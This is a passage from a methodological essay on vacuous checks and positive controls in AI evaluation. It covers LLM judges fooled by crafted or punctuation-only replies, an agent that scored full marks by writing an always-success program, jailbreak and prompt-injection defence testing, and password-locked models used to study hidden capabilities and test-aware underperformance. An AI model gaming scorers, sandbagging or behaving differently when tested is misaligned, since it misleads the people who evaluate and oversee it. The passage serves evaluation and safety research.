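These results don't make AlpacaEval vacuous for ordinary use. The judge passed a reasonable negative control, since ordinary constant replies won less than 1% of the time, and a model that nobody designed to cheat is unlikely to produce one of the crafted replies by chance. The crafted replies matter when someone has a reason to cheat, such as a place on a leaderboard. On τ-bench, an agent can get undeserved credit without anyone cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success requires that capability, and that a faulty scoring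 rule can mislead even if the agent isn't trying to exploit it.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) later reported that GPT-4o, used as a judge, wrongly accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time. These replies are more worrying than the crafted ones, because a broken model could easily produce stray punctuation. The judges trained for the paper had error rates near 0%, so the weakness isn't inherent in using a model as a judge.

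*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) shows judges two identical answers and counts how often they prefer one of them. A judge that called every comparison a tie would get a perfect score on this test but be useless, so the paper also tests whether a judge is useful for real choices. In the main study, which had 102 comparisons, the judge passed the identical-answer test but did not pass the usefulness test. In some other set-ups, the judge was useful but didn't meet the standard on identical answers.

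Constant outputs can also earn full marks when the scorer is not a language model. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out how an existing program compares software versions and write a replacement. The existing program was broken and reported success for every input. The agent noticed this and wrote a program that always reports success, which got full marks because the scorer only checked that the two programs agreed. The agent arguably did as it was asked, since it copied the program's actual behaviour, but the full marks were no evidence that it could write a version comparison. The designers could have caught the fault by checking that the original program gives different answers to inputs that should have different answers.

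Scoring faults are common enough that researchers at Berkeley got perfect scores on six major agent benchmarks without solving a single task, as Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*.

### When doing nothing is right

Deleting every task that the null agent passes would be the easiest way to fix τ-bench, but it would weaken the benchmark's test of whether agents follow company rules. In nearly all the remaining tasks, the agent would have to change something, so the benchmark would hardly penalise an agent that grants every request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that blocking an unsafe action can be the correct outcome, and that a scorer that tracks only task completion will score such cases incorrectly.

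A better solution is to pair each task the agent should refuse with a matched control that differs only in the fact that makes refusal correct. For example, the customer says the same thing in both versions, but the ticket is refundable in only one. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Luo and colleagues' paired sycophancy questions had a similar design.

| Agent | Refusals passed | Twins passed | Average | Pairs passed |
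|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always issues the refund | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Checks the ticket | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent that does nothing still gets 50% on the plain average, so a pair should count as passed only if the agent passes both versions. An agent that ignores the ticket and issues refunds at random with probability p passes a pair with probability (1 − p)p, which is never more than 25%. A score on pairs should therefore be well above 25% before it counts as evidence that the agent checks tickets. The twins also have to differ in the database and not in the customer's message. If the customer mentions that the ticket is non-refundable, an agent can pass both versions without looking anything up.

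Designers could instead require visible evidence of work, such as a record that the agent looked up the booking, or a reply that gives the reason for refusing. Either requirement would deny credit to an agent that returns immediately. But an agent can look up a booking and ignore what it finds. ComtradeBench had a similar flaw, giving marks for "robustness" to agents that logged a retry, whether or not they had retrieved any data. A check on the reason is harder to satisfy without doing the work, but requiring a fixed phrase may reject a good explanation in other words, and judging free text usually takes another language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* cites a study of 9,876 runs on τ²-bench in which such judges identified failed runs with an AUROC of at most 0.65. For refusals that depend on a fact in a database, twins are more reliable, since the scorer can keep using the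 exact comparison that already works for tasks that require a change.

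## Safety tests that come out clean for safe and unsafe models alike

An agent that does nothing can pass a task in which the right response is to refuse. Similarly, a safety test that can't detect harm gives a clean result for safe and unsafe models alike. If researchers send a model hundreds of harmful requests and see no harmful output, how strongly this suggests that the model is safe depends on how likely the same test was to find harm in an unsafe one.

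### What zero harmful outputs shows

Call each attempt to get harmful output from a model a trial. Let q₁ be the chance that a trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from a safer one. If the n trials are independent, all of them come out clean with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ for the unsafe model and (1 − q₀)ⁿ for the safer one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore

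[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Here the ratio is unsafe over safer, so 1 still means no evidence, and values closer to 0 are stronger evidence of safety.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose an unsafe model produces harmful output on 0.1% of the requests and a safer model on 0.05%. The unsafe model then has a 59% chance of a clean result and the safer one a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is the safer one. If harmful output is ten times as common in both models, the ratio is 0.07 and a clean result is strong evidence.

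| q₁ (unsafe) | q₀ (safer) | Trials | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Belief that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 520 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | any number | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |

A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make an attack a good test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safer models, its failures give no evidence of safety, however often researchers repeat it. One failure of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safer ones gives slightly more evidence of safety than five failures of an attack with rates of 90% and 85%. The rates of 10% and above are illustrative.

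When both rates are small, the ratio is approximately e^(−n(q₁ − q₀)), so testing for a harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many trials. If the safer model's rate is half the unsafe model's, reaching a ratio of 0.1 takes 458 clean trials when the unsafe model's rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1%, and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts. Such sets provide very little evidence about rare harms, though they can provide good evidence about common ones.

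A clean result that can't distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% can still support a weaker claim. If 520 independent trials produce no harmful outputs, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. Developers could report this bound without running more trials, and it is more informative than saying they observed no harm.

Kaur also points out that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is true at rates of 1% and 0.5%, but both results favour the safer model. The unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 trials, so seeing only one has a likelihood ratio of 0.15. But one reproducible example refutes the claim that a model can never produce a certain output.

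### Prompts that are not independent

The formula multiplies probabilities across trials, so it is valid only if the trials are independent given the kind of model under test. Test prompts often aren't independent, because their writers produce many versions of the same request. Suppose the 520 prompts are 52 requests, each worded in ten ways, and a model always responds to the ten versions alike. Then there are only 52 independent trials. With harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio rises from 0.07 to 0.77, which makes the clean result much weaker evidence.

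Real prompts usually fall in between. If they come in groups of size m and responses within a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, this reduces 520 trials to about 274, which gives a ratio of roughly 0.25. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation, but positive correlation within groups clearly lowers the effective number of trials.

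This problem is worse when an expert adapts each attempt to the model's last response, because a hundred such attempts make up one trial. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different expert who hasn't seen the first expert's results.

Reports don't always give enough detail to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't estimate the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users than the share of risky prompts.

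Independent test prompts are not necessarily representative. A model could produce no harm on the test set and a lot of harm on requests the test set leaves out, and more prompts of the same kind would not reveal it.

### Attacks too weak to break anything

Researchers studying image classifiers ran into uninformative clean results years before language models were common. An *adversarial example* is an image changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report its *robust accuracy*, the share of attacked images that the classifier still gets right. This figure is high if the defence works, but also if the attack has a bug.

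Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend checks whose results are known in advance:

- An attack with no limit on its changes must succeed on every image, because it could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- If an attack may change every pixel by half of its full range, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing, because the attack can turn any image solid grey.
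- Allowing larger changes must not make an attack less successful.
- An attack that improves its changes over many steps should beat a single-step attack, and an attack that uses the model's internals should beat one that sees only its outputs.

These checks test only the attack, and an attack can pass them and still miss small input changes that would fool the model. Carlini and colleagues warn that completing their full checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. As positive controls, they also suggest attacking a similar model without the defence and a model that is broken on purpose.

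Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed this idea into a test that plants an adversarial example in the defended network itself. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the image, some with changes well inside the permitted limit and some with changes exactly at the limit.
2. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the two groups of copies.
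3. Check that the separation is perfect. The copies at the limit are now adversarial examples, because the modified network puts them in a different class from the original image.
4. Run the original attack on the modified network and record whether it finds an adversarial example.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95. They applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original attacks on 11 of them failed the test. One attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of images. Its code had left part of the network in training mode, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. Fixing this and running the attack for more steps raised the score to 1.0. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

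Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the original attack ignored the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks on this kind of defence twice, once with planted examples that the detector accepts and once with examples that it rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but should struggle to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

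Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the attack tried to change the classifier's predicted label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected mistakes. The test couldn't expose this flaw because the modified network starts with perfect accuracy. In the other, the planted examples were so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time. For this reason, Zimmermann and colleagues compare every attack with a random one. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random changes then succeed nearly as often, passing is little evidence that the evaluation is sound.

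Two of the 13 flawed evaluations passed the test, compared with 9 of the 13 stronger attacks that broke the same defences. An attack that could break the defence was therefore about 4.5 times as likely to pass as one that couldn't. This likelihood ratio is rough, because the sample is small and most of the defences were already known to be broken. The other four stronger attacks failed the test, but the adversarial examples they found are still valid, so a poor score casts doubt only on an attack's failure to find such examples.

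### Defences tested only on known attacks

An attack can also work as intended and still be a poor test. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, and a *prompt injection* hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. Researchers often use fixed collections of old attacks to test defences against both. If they designed the defence using similar attacks, the old ones will probably fail whether or not the defence would stop a new one. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that the defence is robust.

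*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against people.

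No defence in the study held up, so the results don't show what a pass would look like. This matters little for the claim that a defence stops determined attackers, since a single confirmed break refutes it. It would matter more for ranking the defences, because attacks with a very large budget may break good and bad defences alike. Nasr and colleagues say they did not aim to compare defences or measure how hard each is to break. Defences may be able to pass a demanding test, since Zimmermann and colleagues report that in image classification, adversarial training (training a network on attacked images) had survived repeated attempts to break it.

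### Judges that miscount harm

Red-teamers usually produce too many responses to read, so an automated judge decides which ones are harmful. The simplest judges search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

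They then compared several judges' scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). They also measured how closely each judge's ranking of 17 jailbreaks matched the human ranking, using a correlation that is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when they are reversed.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Correlation with human ranking of jailbreaks |
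|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.846 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the attacks with the fewest refusals may get the least useful answers. Their own judge scores a refusal as zero and any other response by how specific and convincing it is.

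A judge that misses harm is more dangerous for a safety test, because it makes unsafe models look safe. OpenAI's moderation tool checks for toxic content, so it can miss a harmful answer that is polite. On responses that people had rated above zero, its scores were off by an average of 0.761.

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the judge misses harmful responses. Suppose an unsafe model responds harmfully 1% of the time and a safe model 0.5% of the time, and each is tested on 520 trials. With a perfect judge, the unsafe model is 0.07 times as likely as the safe one to produce a clean result, so a clean result lowers a 50% belief that the model is unsafe to 7%. If the judge catches only one harmful response in five, the detected rates fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, the ratio rises to 0.59, and the belief falls only to 37%. If the judge catches nothing, the ratio is 1 and the belief stays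 at 50%.

Judges have improved. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT came second on both, with 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES's developers created the first set, which might have favoured it, but another team created the second.

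These accuracies should be compared with a baseline too. Only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every response harmless would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the responses it labelled as successful jailbreaks were not.

### When attack success rates are comparable

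An *attack success rate* is usually the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing these rates. *Conceptual coherence* requires the rates to estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to measure its own quantity accurately.

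They give an example that fails the first condition. A paper reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for an older one. The older attack got one response to each request, while the new one got 392 and submitted the most promising to the judge. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The new attack could therefore have scored higher just because it had more attempts.

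A fair control for a jailbreak makes the same number of attempts without it. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this control on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model, sampling 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests. At least one response was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study that used the same requests and about 50 attempts per jailbreak, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88%, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

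Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. A safe model would answer a harmless request as readily as an unsafe model would, so q₁ and q₀ are both high and the result is little evidence of whether a model is safe. In some categories, models complied with 80 to 94% of the requests without any jailbreak.

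Judges can also distort a comparison by making different mistakes on different models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two models with a true rate of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates can still be 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second:

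- First model: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- Second model: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second model looks less safe only because the judge flags more of its responses. Testing the judge on human-labelled responses from each model would reveal the problem, and researchers could then correct it by solving the equation for α. Overall accuracy would not reveal it, because it is the same for both models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack, but say researchers rarely do this.

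Red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour can still be informative, because one genuine example shows that a model can misbehave, however few of the attempts succeed.

### Showing that a model lacks a capability

Developers also use clean results to argue that a model can't do something dangerous. They try to bring out the model's best performance on the task by prompting or fine-tuning it, which is called *elicitation*. If the model still fails, they conclude that it lacks the capability. But a capable model also fails if the elicitation is poor.

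A model that lacks a capability almost never demonstrates it, so q₀ is about 0. The likelihood ratio of a failure in one complete attempt at elicitation is therefore about 1 − q₁, the chance that elicitation misses a capability the model has. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model that is known to have the capability but doesn't show it by default.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a way to build such a control. The researchers fine-tuned language models to perform well when a prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. This is a good control because researchers can use the password to confirm that the capability is present, so if elicitation fails without it, the elicitation is at fault.

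Suppose a team's method recovers the hidden capability in 18 of 20 locked models. If the method then fails on a new model, that failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers a 50% belief that the model has the capability to 9%. If the method works on only 4 of the 20, the ratio is 0.8 and the belief falls only to 44%. In either case, the team could truthfully report that it found no sign of the capability.

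The estimate carries over only if the new model resembles the locked ones. Researchers trained the locked models to hide their abilities in a particular way, and fine-tuning might undo this more easily than it would overcome a model's own attempt to underperform. Fine-tuning would have even more difficulty with a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. In either case the true q₁ is lower than the measured one, so a failure to find a capability is weaker evidence than the measured rate suggests. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models of this kind for reference but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them. Without that rate, readers can't judge how strongly such a failure indicates that the capability is absent.

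### An honesty test that could not record a true claim

A test can also be set up so that one kind of result always counts against the model. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (Bronder, 2026) uses a text adventure to study whether models make false claims about their own progress. GLM-5.2 explores a set of sites on a limited budget and can end the game by declaring its quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. The software can check that declaration against the state of the game, so no judge is needed.

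The player completes the quest by marking the right site with the right code word. The game then ends immediately as a win, before the player can declare anything, so every recorded claim of completion is false. In the final experiment, all 85 completion claims in 300 games were false. That share would be 100% for any model that made a claim, so it is no evidence about GLM-5.2's honesty.

The number of claims is more informative, because a cautious player could have made none. Bronder acknowledges the restriction, uses the data only to measure unsupported claims, and draws no conclusions about the model's character. But even the number depends heavily on what the rules tell the player. When they didn't say what counted as completion, 18 of 59 games ended in a false verdict. After Bronder added one sentence explaining this, none of 58 did.

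Part of that drop came from players making fewer declarations. Only 10 of the 58 games reached one, compared with 43 of the 59 before. None of the ten produced a false verdict. If the false share had stayed at 18 in 43, the chance of seeing no false verdicts in ten independent declarations would have been only 0.4%, so the explanation probably did help. But the 95% upper bound on the false-verdict rate is still 26%, and the ten games came from only six different set-ups.

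An early version of the game had no "incomplete" verdict, so players had no way to report uncertainty. When Bronder added it and reran four set-ups, 28 of 40 games ended with the new verdict. Claims of completion fell from 22 to 7, and claims that the quest was unreachable fell from 16 to 0. The software also recorded some claims that the player hadn't made. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the model that translated its messages into game commands entered a declaration of completion with 75% confidence.

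A positive control would have exposed the missing true claims before any model played. Researchers could write a scripted player that finishes the quest and then says so, and check that the software records a true claim. The game would pass only if it prompted the player for the declaration before announcing a win. The game would also need easier quests, since GLM-5.2 won no games in the main experiments.

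## How to build a control that can fail, and how to test it

Researchers could have caught most of the vacuous checks described so far by running each one on cases where they already knew the claim was false. A fuller procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim and the strongest rival explanation for the same result.
2. Write down beforehand which result would count against the claim.
3. Match the control to the real treatment on everything except what separates the claim from its rival.
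4. Run a positive control to see how often the check passes when the claim is true.
5. Plant a fault and see whether the check catches it.
6. Report both pass rates next to the result.

### An invented example

Suppose a team claims that one direction in a customer-service model's activations represents the customer's anger, and that the model uses it to decide whether to apologise. The team found the direction by subtracting the average activations for 200 calm messages from the average for 200 angry ones. The model apologises in reply to 80% of 400 new angry messages. The rate falls to 44% when the team removes this direction, and stays at 80% when they remove a random direction instead.

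The strongest rival explanation is that the direction represents shouting. Angry customers often type in capitals, and a model that apologises to anyone who shouts could produce the same numbers. Removing a random direction would leave the apology rate at about 80% under either explanation, so that control can't distinguish them. The team therefore builds a "shouting direction" from 200 cheerful messages, each typed once normally and once in capitals with exclamation marks. Removing this direction should have little effect on apologies if the claim is right, and about as much effect as removing the original direction if the rival explanation is right.

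Before running this control, the team writes down a threshold. The original direction lowered the apology rate by 36 percentage points, so the claim fails if the shouting direction lowers it by 18 points or more. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend fixing criteria before seeing any outputs. If researchers can adjust a criterion afterwards, they can no longer measure how often a false claim would have met it.

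The two edits should also be about the same size. For any causal claim, Eftekharizadeh requires the tested direction and its control to change the activations by comparable amounts in the actual experiment. Suppose the original direction holds 3% of the activations' squared length and the shouting direction holds 4%. Removing 87% of the shouting component changes the activations by 0.87² × 4%, or about 3%, of their squared length, which matches the other edit. The team should also report the effect of removing the whole component, because the model might still be able to use the remaining 13%.

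The control also needs the same freedom as the original analysis. If the team tried 20 layers and kept the one with the largest effect, it should do the same for the shouting direction. Kamitani and Shirakawa show how much selection can matter. If a false claim passes one analysis with probability γ, it passes at least one of m independent analyses with probability

1 − (1 − γ)ᵐ.

In their illustrative example, a false claim passes a single planned analysis with probability γ = 0.02 and a true claim passes with probability 0.9, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 45. If researchers run 20 analyses and report the best, a false claim passes 33% of the time and the ratio falls to 2.7. With 35 analyses, a false claim is more likely to pass than not. A control run through only one of the analyses would not detect this increase in false passes.

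### Measuring both pass rates

The team now needs models for which it knows the answer. As positive controls, it fine-tunes 20 copies of the model to apologise according to the customer's mood, using training messages in which happy and angry customers shout equally often. It plants a fault in another 20 copies by fine-tuning them to apologise to anyone who shouts, which makes the team's claim false for them. The team then runs the whole analysis on all 40 copies, including the search for the original direction.

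| Control | Passes, mood copies | Passes, shouting copies | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 | 50% |
| Shouting direction | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 8.5 | 89% |

On the real model, removing the shouting direction lowers the apology rate by 9 points, from 80% to 71%, so the claim passes. The random-direction control also passed, but it adds no evidence because it passed on every copy.

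Twenty copies of each kind give only rough rates. The 95% intervals run from 62% to 97% for the mood copies and from 1% to 32% for the shouting copies. With the low end of the first interval and the high end of the second, the likelihood ratio is only about 2. With 100 copies of each kind and the same observed rates, that ratio would be 4.3.

The two rates are the positive and null acceptance rates from *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, and they apply only to the rival that the team built into its copies. If the direction actually carries requests for refunds, the shouting copies can't be used to estimate how often the check would pass. For that, the team would need copies that apologise to anyone who wants a refund.

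Positive controls can go wrong too, as the gradient-based ones in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did in Pythia-410M. The paper chose the layers where it relied on these controls using the same score it used to measure detection, so the detection rates depend partly on that choice. Choosing the layers with a separate score would avoid this.

Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment has a cleaner example. One of its measurements estimates the exponent at which a behavioural loss grows along a direction. An exponent of 2 means ordinary growth, and 4 means growth that is much flatter near the start. Before measuring the persona, Nadaf required the estimator to return about 2 for both a random set of weights and a planted ordinary direction, and more than 3 for a planted direction with fourth-power growth. It returned 2.002, 2.00 and 4.00. It then returned 2 everywhere for the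 persona, which is informative because the test on the fourth-power direction had shown that the estimator could return a different value.

Even a working positive control may involve a much larger effect than the one under study. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on emotion and audio, makes this point about physiological recordings. It recommends using the variation in the actual measurements to calculate the smallest effect the design could have detected. Using a nominal effect size instead can make the required sample size wrong by a factor of ten. In another test the paper describes, cleaning the recordings made a known effect easier to detect but did not strengthen the effect of interest, so insensitive measurement became a less likely explanation for the negative result.

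### A third verdict

The team should also plant a fault in its own code. If it deletes the line that removes the shouting direction, the apology rate stays at 80%, so the control shows no drop and the claim passes with the best possible score. Any bug that stops the control from running would have the same effect.

The remedy is to confirm that the activations changed by the planned 3%, and to return "unable to determine" if they didn't. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes a *release gate* (software that blocks a new version of a program if its checks fail) that lacked such a verdict. A database was not ready when the gate ran, so neither of the two false-alarm checks ran, and only six of the eight consistency checks did. The gate looked for violations only among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and printed a pass. This continued for about two weeks.

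Jeon added the third verdict and made the gate compare the number of completed checks with the number expected. The next build failed. Jeon also wrote 11 tests for the new decision rule, and six of them failed on the old code. Jeon learned to test every gate on an input where all the cases fail, because an input where everything works can't expose this fault.

The repair made sure the checks ran, but not that they were any good. Jeon later found that one of the detectors behind the gate was firing by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points. All of this comes from a single author's account of a private system, so it shows that the fault can happen, but not how common it is.

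### Vacuity detection

Hardware engineers automated part of this work more than twenty years ago. They use *model checkers*, programs that test whether a property holds in every possible run of a design. For example, the property "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement" holds in a design that never generates a request, even if the acknowledgement circuit is broken.

*Vacuity detection* finds such cases by making part of the property impossible to satisfy and checking again. If no acknowledgement can ever arrive, the property holds only when no request ever occurs. If the design still passes, the original result did not depend on acknowledgements.

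Beer and colleagues introduced the method after noticing the problem in hardware verification at IBM. Hill quotes their report that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in a design's first verification runs, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure comes from one company, but it suggests that vacuous passes were routine even among specialists. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, commercial model checkers now routinely run vacuity detection, but the hand-written gates used to decide whether an AI agent has finished its work have no equivalent.

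Access-control rules are simple enough to check directly. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* found 12 vacuous rules among 113 that three language models had written from descriptions of public policies. The two authors also planted the fault in six rules by using the informal names from the descriptions instead of the system's names. None of the six covered any request, but the original check accepted them all. The authors didn't write the policies and they checked every possible request, so their count is more reliable than most of the self-measured figures in this area, though it covers only five policies.

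*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applies vacuity detection to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a rule requiring an agent that steps on an activation square to visit a reset square later. One route to the goal visits both squares, and another avoids the activation square. Both routes take eight moves and satisfy the rules, but only the first shows that the agent can carry out a reset.

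To tell them apart automatically, Bacchiani checks whether each successful run would still satisfy the rules if resetting were impossible. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that would. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the rules scored 0.237 higher on average than other agents with matching performance. Agents that also got credit for progress scored 0.165 lower. Success rates alone would not have shown this difference. In Taxi, another standard game, every trained agent avoided the situation that would have triggered a maintenance rule, so their perfect record on that rule is not evidence of how they would behave if it applied.

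Bacchiani proves that weakening a rule, retraining the agent and comparing the results can fail to show whether the rule influenced training. If some policy always satisfies the strict rules, it also always satisfies the weaker ones, so it earns the maximum reward under both. The two training runs may then produce the same policy, or different policies by chance.

Bacchiani examined 4,526 places in 173 published specifications where a researcher could try this, and only 631 (14%) passed a basic screen for invalid comparisons. A positive control showed that a better comparison works. One group of agents had to visit the activation square and another had to avoid it. Their behaviour differed by 0.618, while chance differences would rarely exceed 0.026. Bacchiani is the only author, but most of the environments and all the screened specifications came from other researchers.

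### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* means planting faults on purpose and counting how many a set of checks catches. Software engineers usually plant them in the program being tested. Researchers testing a checker can plant faults either in its input or in the checker itself, and the two kinds of fault reveal different problems.

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) tests language-model judges that compare diagrams of a software design with a written description. The study planted faults in the diagrams and left the descriptions unchanged, which produced 547 faulty pairs. Across six versions of the judge, the catch rate was 82.4%, according to Hill's account, and the automated scores put 11 of the 15 pairs of judges in the same order as human assessments did. The catch rate for each kind of fault also shows which kinds a judge misses.

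A high catch rate isn't enough, because a judge that flagged everything would catch most faults too. The paper therefore says people still have to assess false alarms. Some of the planted changes may also have left the diagram acceptable, and a good judge would lose marks for correctly ignoring them.

Planting faults in the input can fail to reveal that a checker never reads it. Hill describes MASC, a project that planted misuses of encryption in software to test nine detectors. One detector flagged the outdated cipher "DES" but missed "des", a gap that planted faults can find. The same detector had analysed only 871 of 2,515 altered Android programs, but the MASC researchers said they discovered this separately, not through their planted faults.

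Hill planted faults in the verifier that had accepted an empty evidence file. The verifier contained 112 refusal statements, lines that record a reason for rejecting a submission. Hill deleted them one at a time and reran every test after each deletion. The tests included a valid submission that the verifier had to accept and 16 doctored ones that it had to reject. Every test still passed after 75 of the 112 deletions.

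| Version of the verifier | Refusals tested | Deletions that a test caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hill's repairs | 112 | 37 | 33% |
| After repairing four known flaws | 119 | 39 | 33% |
| After adding tests for the surviving refusals | 119 | 112 | 94% |
| Later version | 143 | 143 | 100% |

On their own, the 16 doctored submissions caught only 10 deletions, and they could never have caught more than 16. Each submission can catch at most one deletion, because it gets through only when the deleted refusal is the only one it triggers. If it triggers two, deleting either one leaves the other to reject it.

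The four repairs fixed real flaws but left the score on the original 112 refusals at 37. They also added seven refusals, only two of which the tests covered. As Hill acknowledges, the jump to 94% is less impressive than it looks, because a test written to trigger a particular refusal will almost always fail when that refusal is removed. Some of the 75 refusals might also have been unreachable, although later work on the verifier found only five lines that no submission could reach.

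A verifier with a perfect score can still be wrong. An outside engineer replaced a file in a submission with a link to a file elsewhere on the computer, and the version with the 100% score accepted the submission. Nobody had written a refusal for this case, so deleting refusals could not reveal the gap. Hill wrote the verifier, the tests and the tool that deleted the refusals, and measured only this system. The 33% is therefore weak evidence about other verifiers, but other developers can use the method on theirs.

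Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, planted vacuous tests in a system where AI agents write all the code and proofs. There were seven kinds:

- a test that the system skips
- a test with an empty body
- an assertion that is always true
- a failing comparison followed by a command that hides the failure
- a comparison of a file with itself
- a test with an empty expected output
- an example theorem that is trivially true

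The system accepted all seven. After the agents added a vacuity check, it accepted none. The check also flagged nothing in the system's existing code, so it doesn't reject everything.

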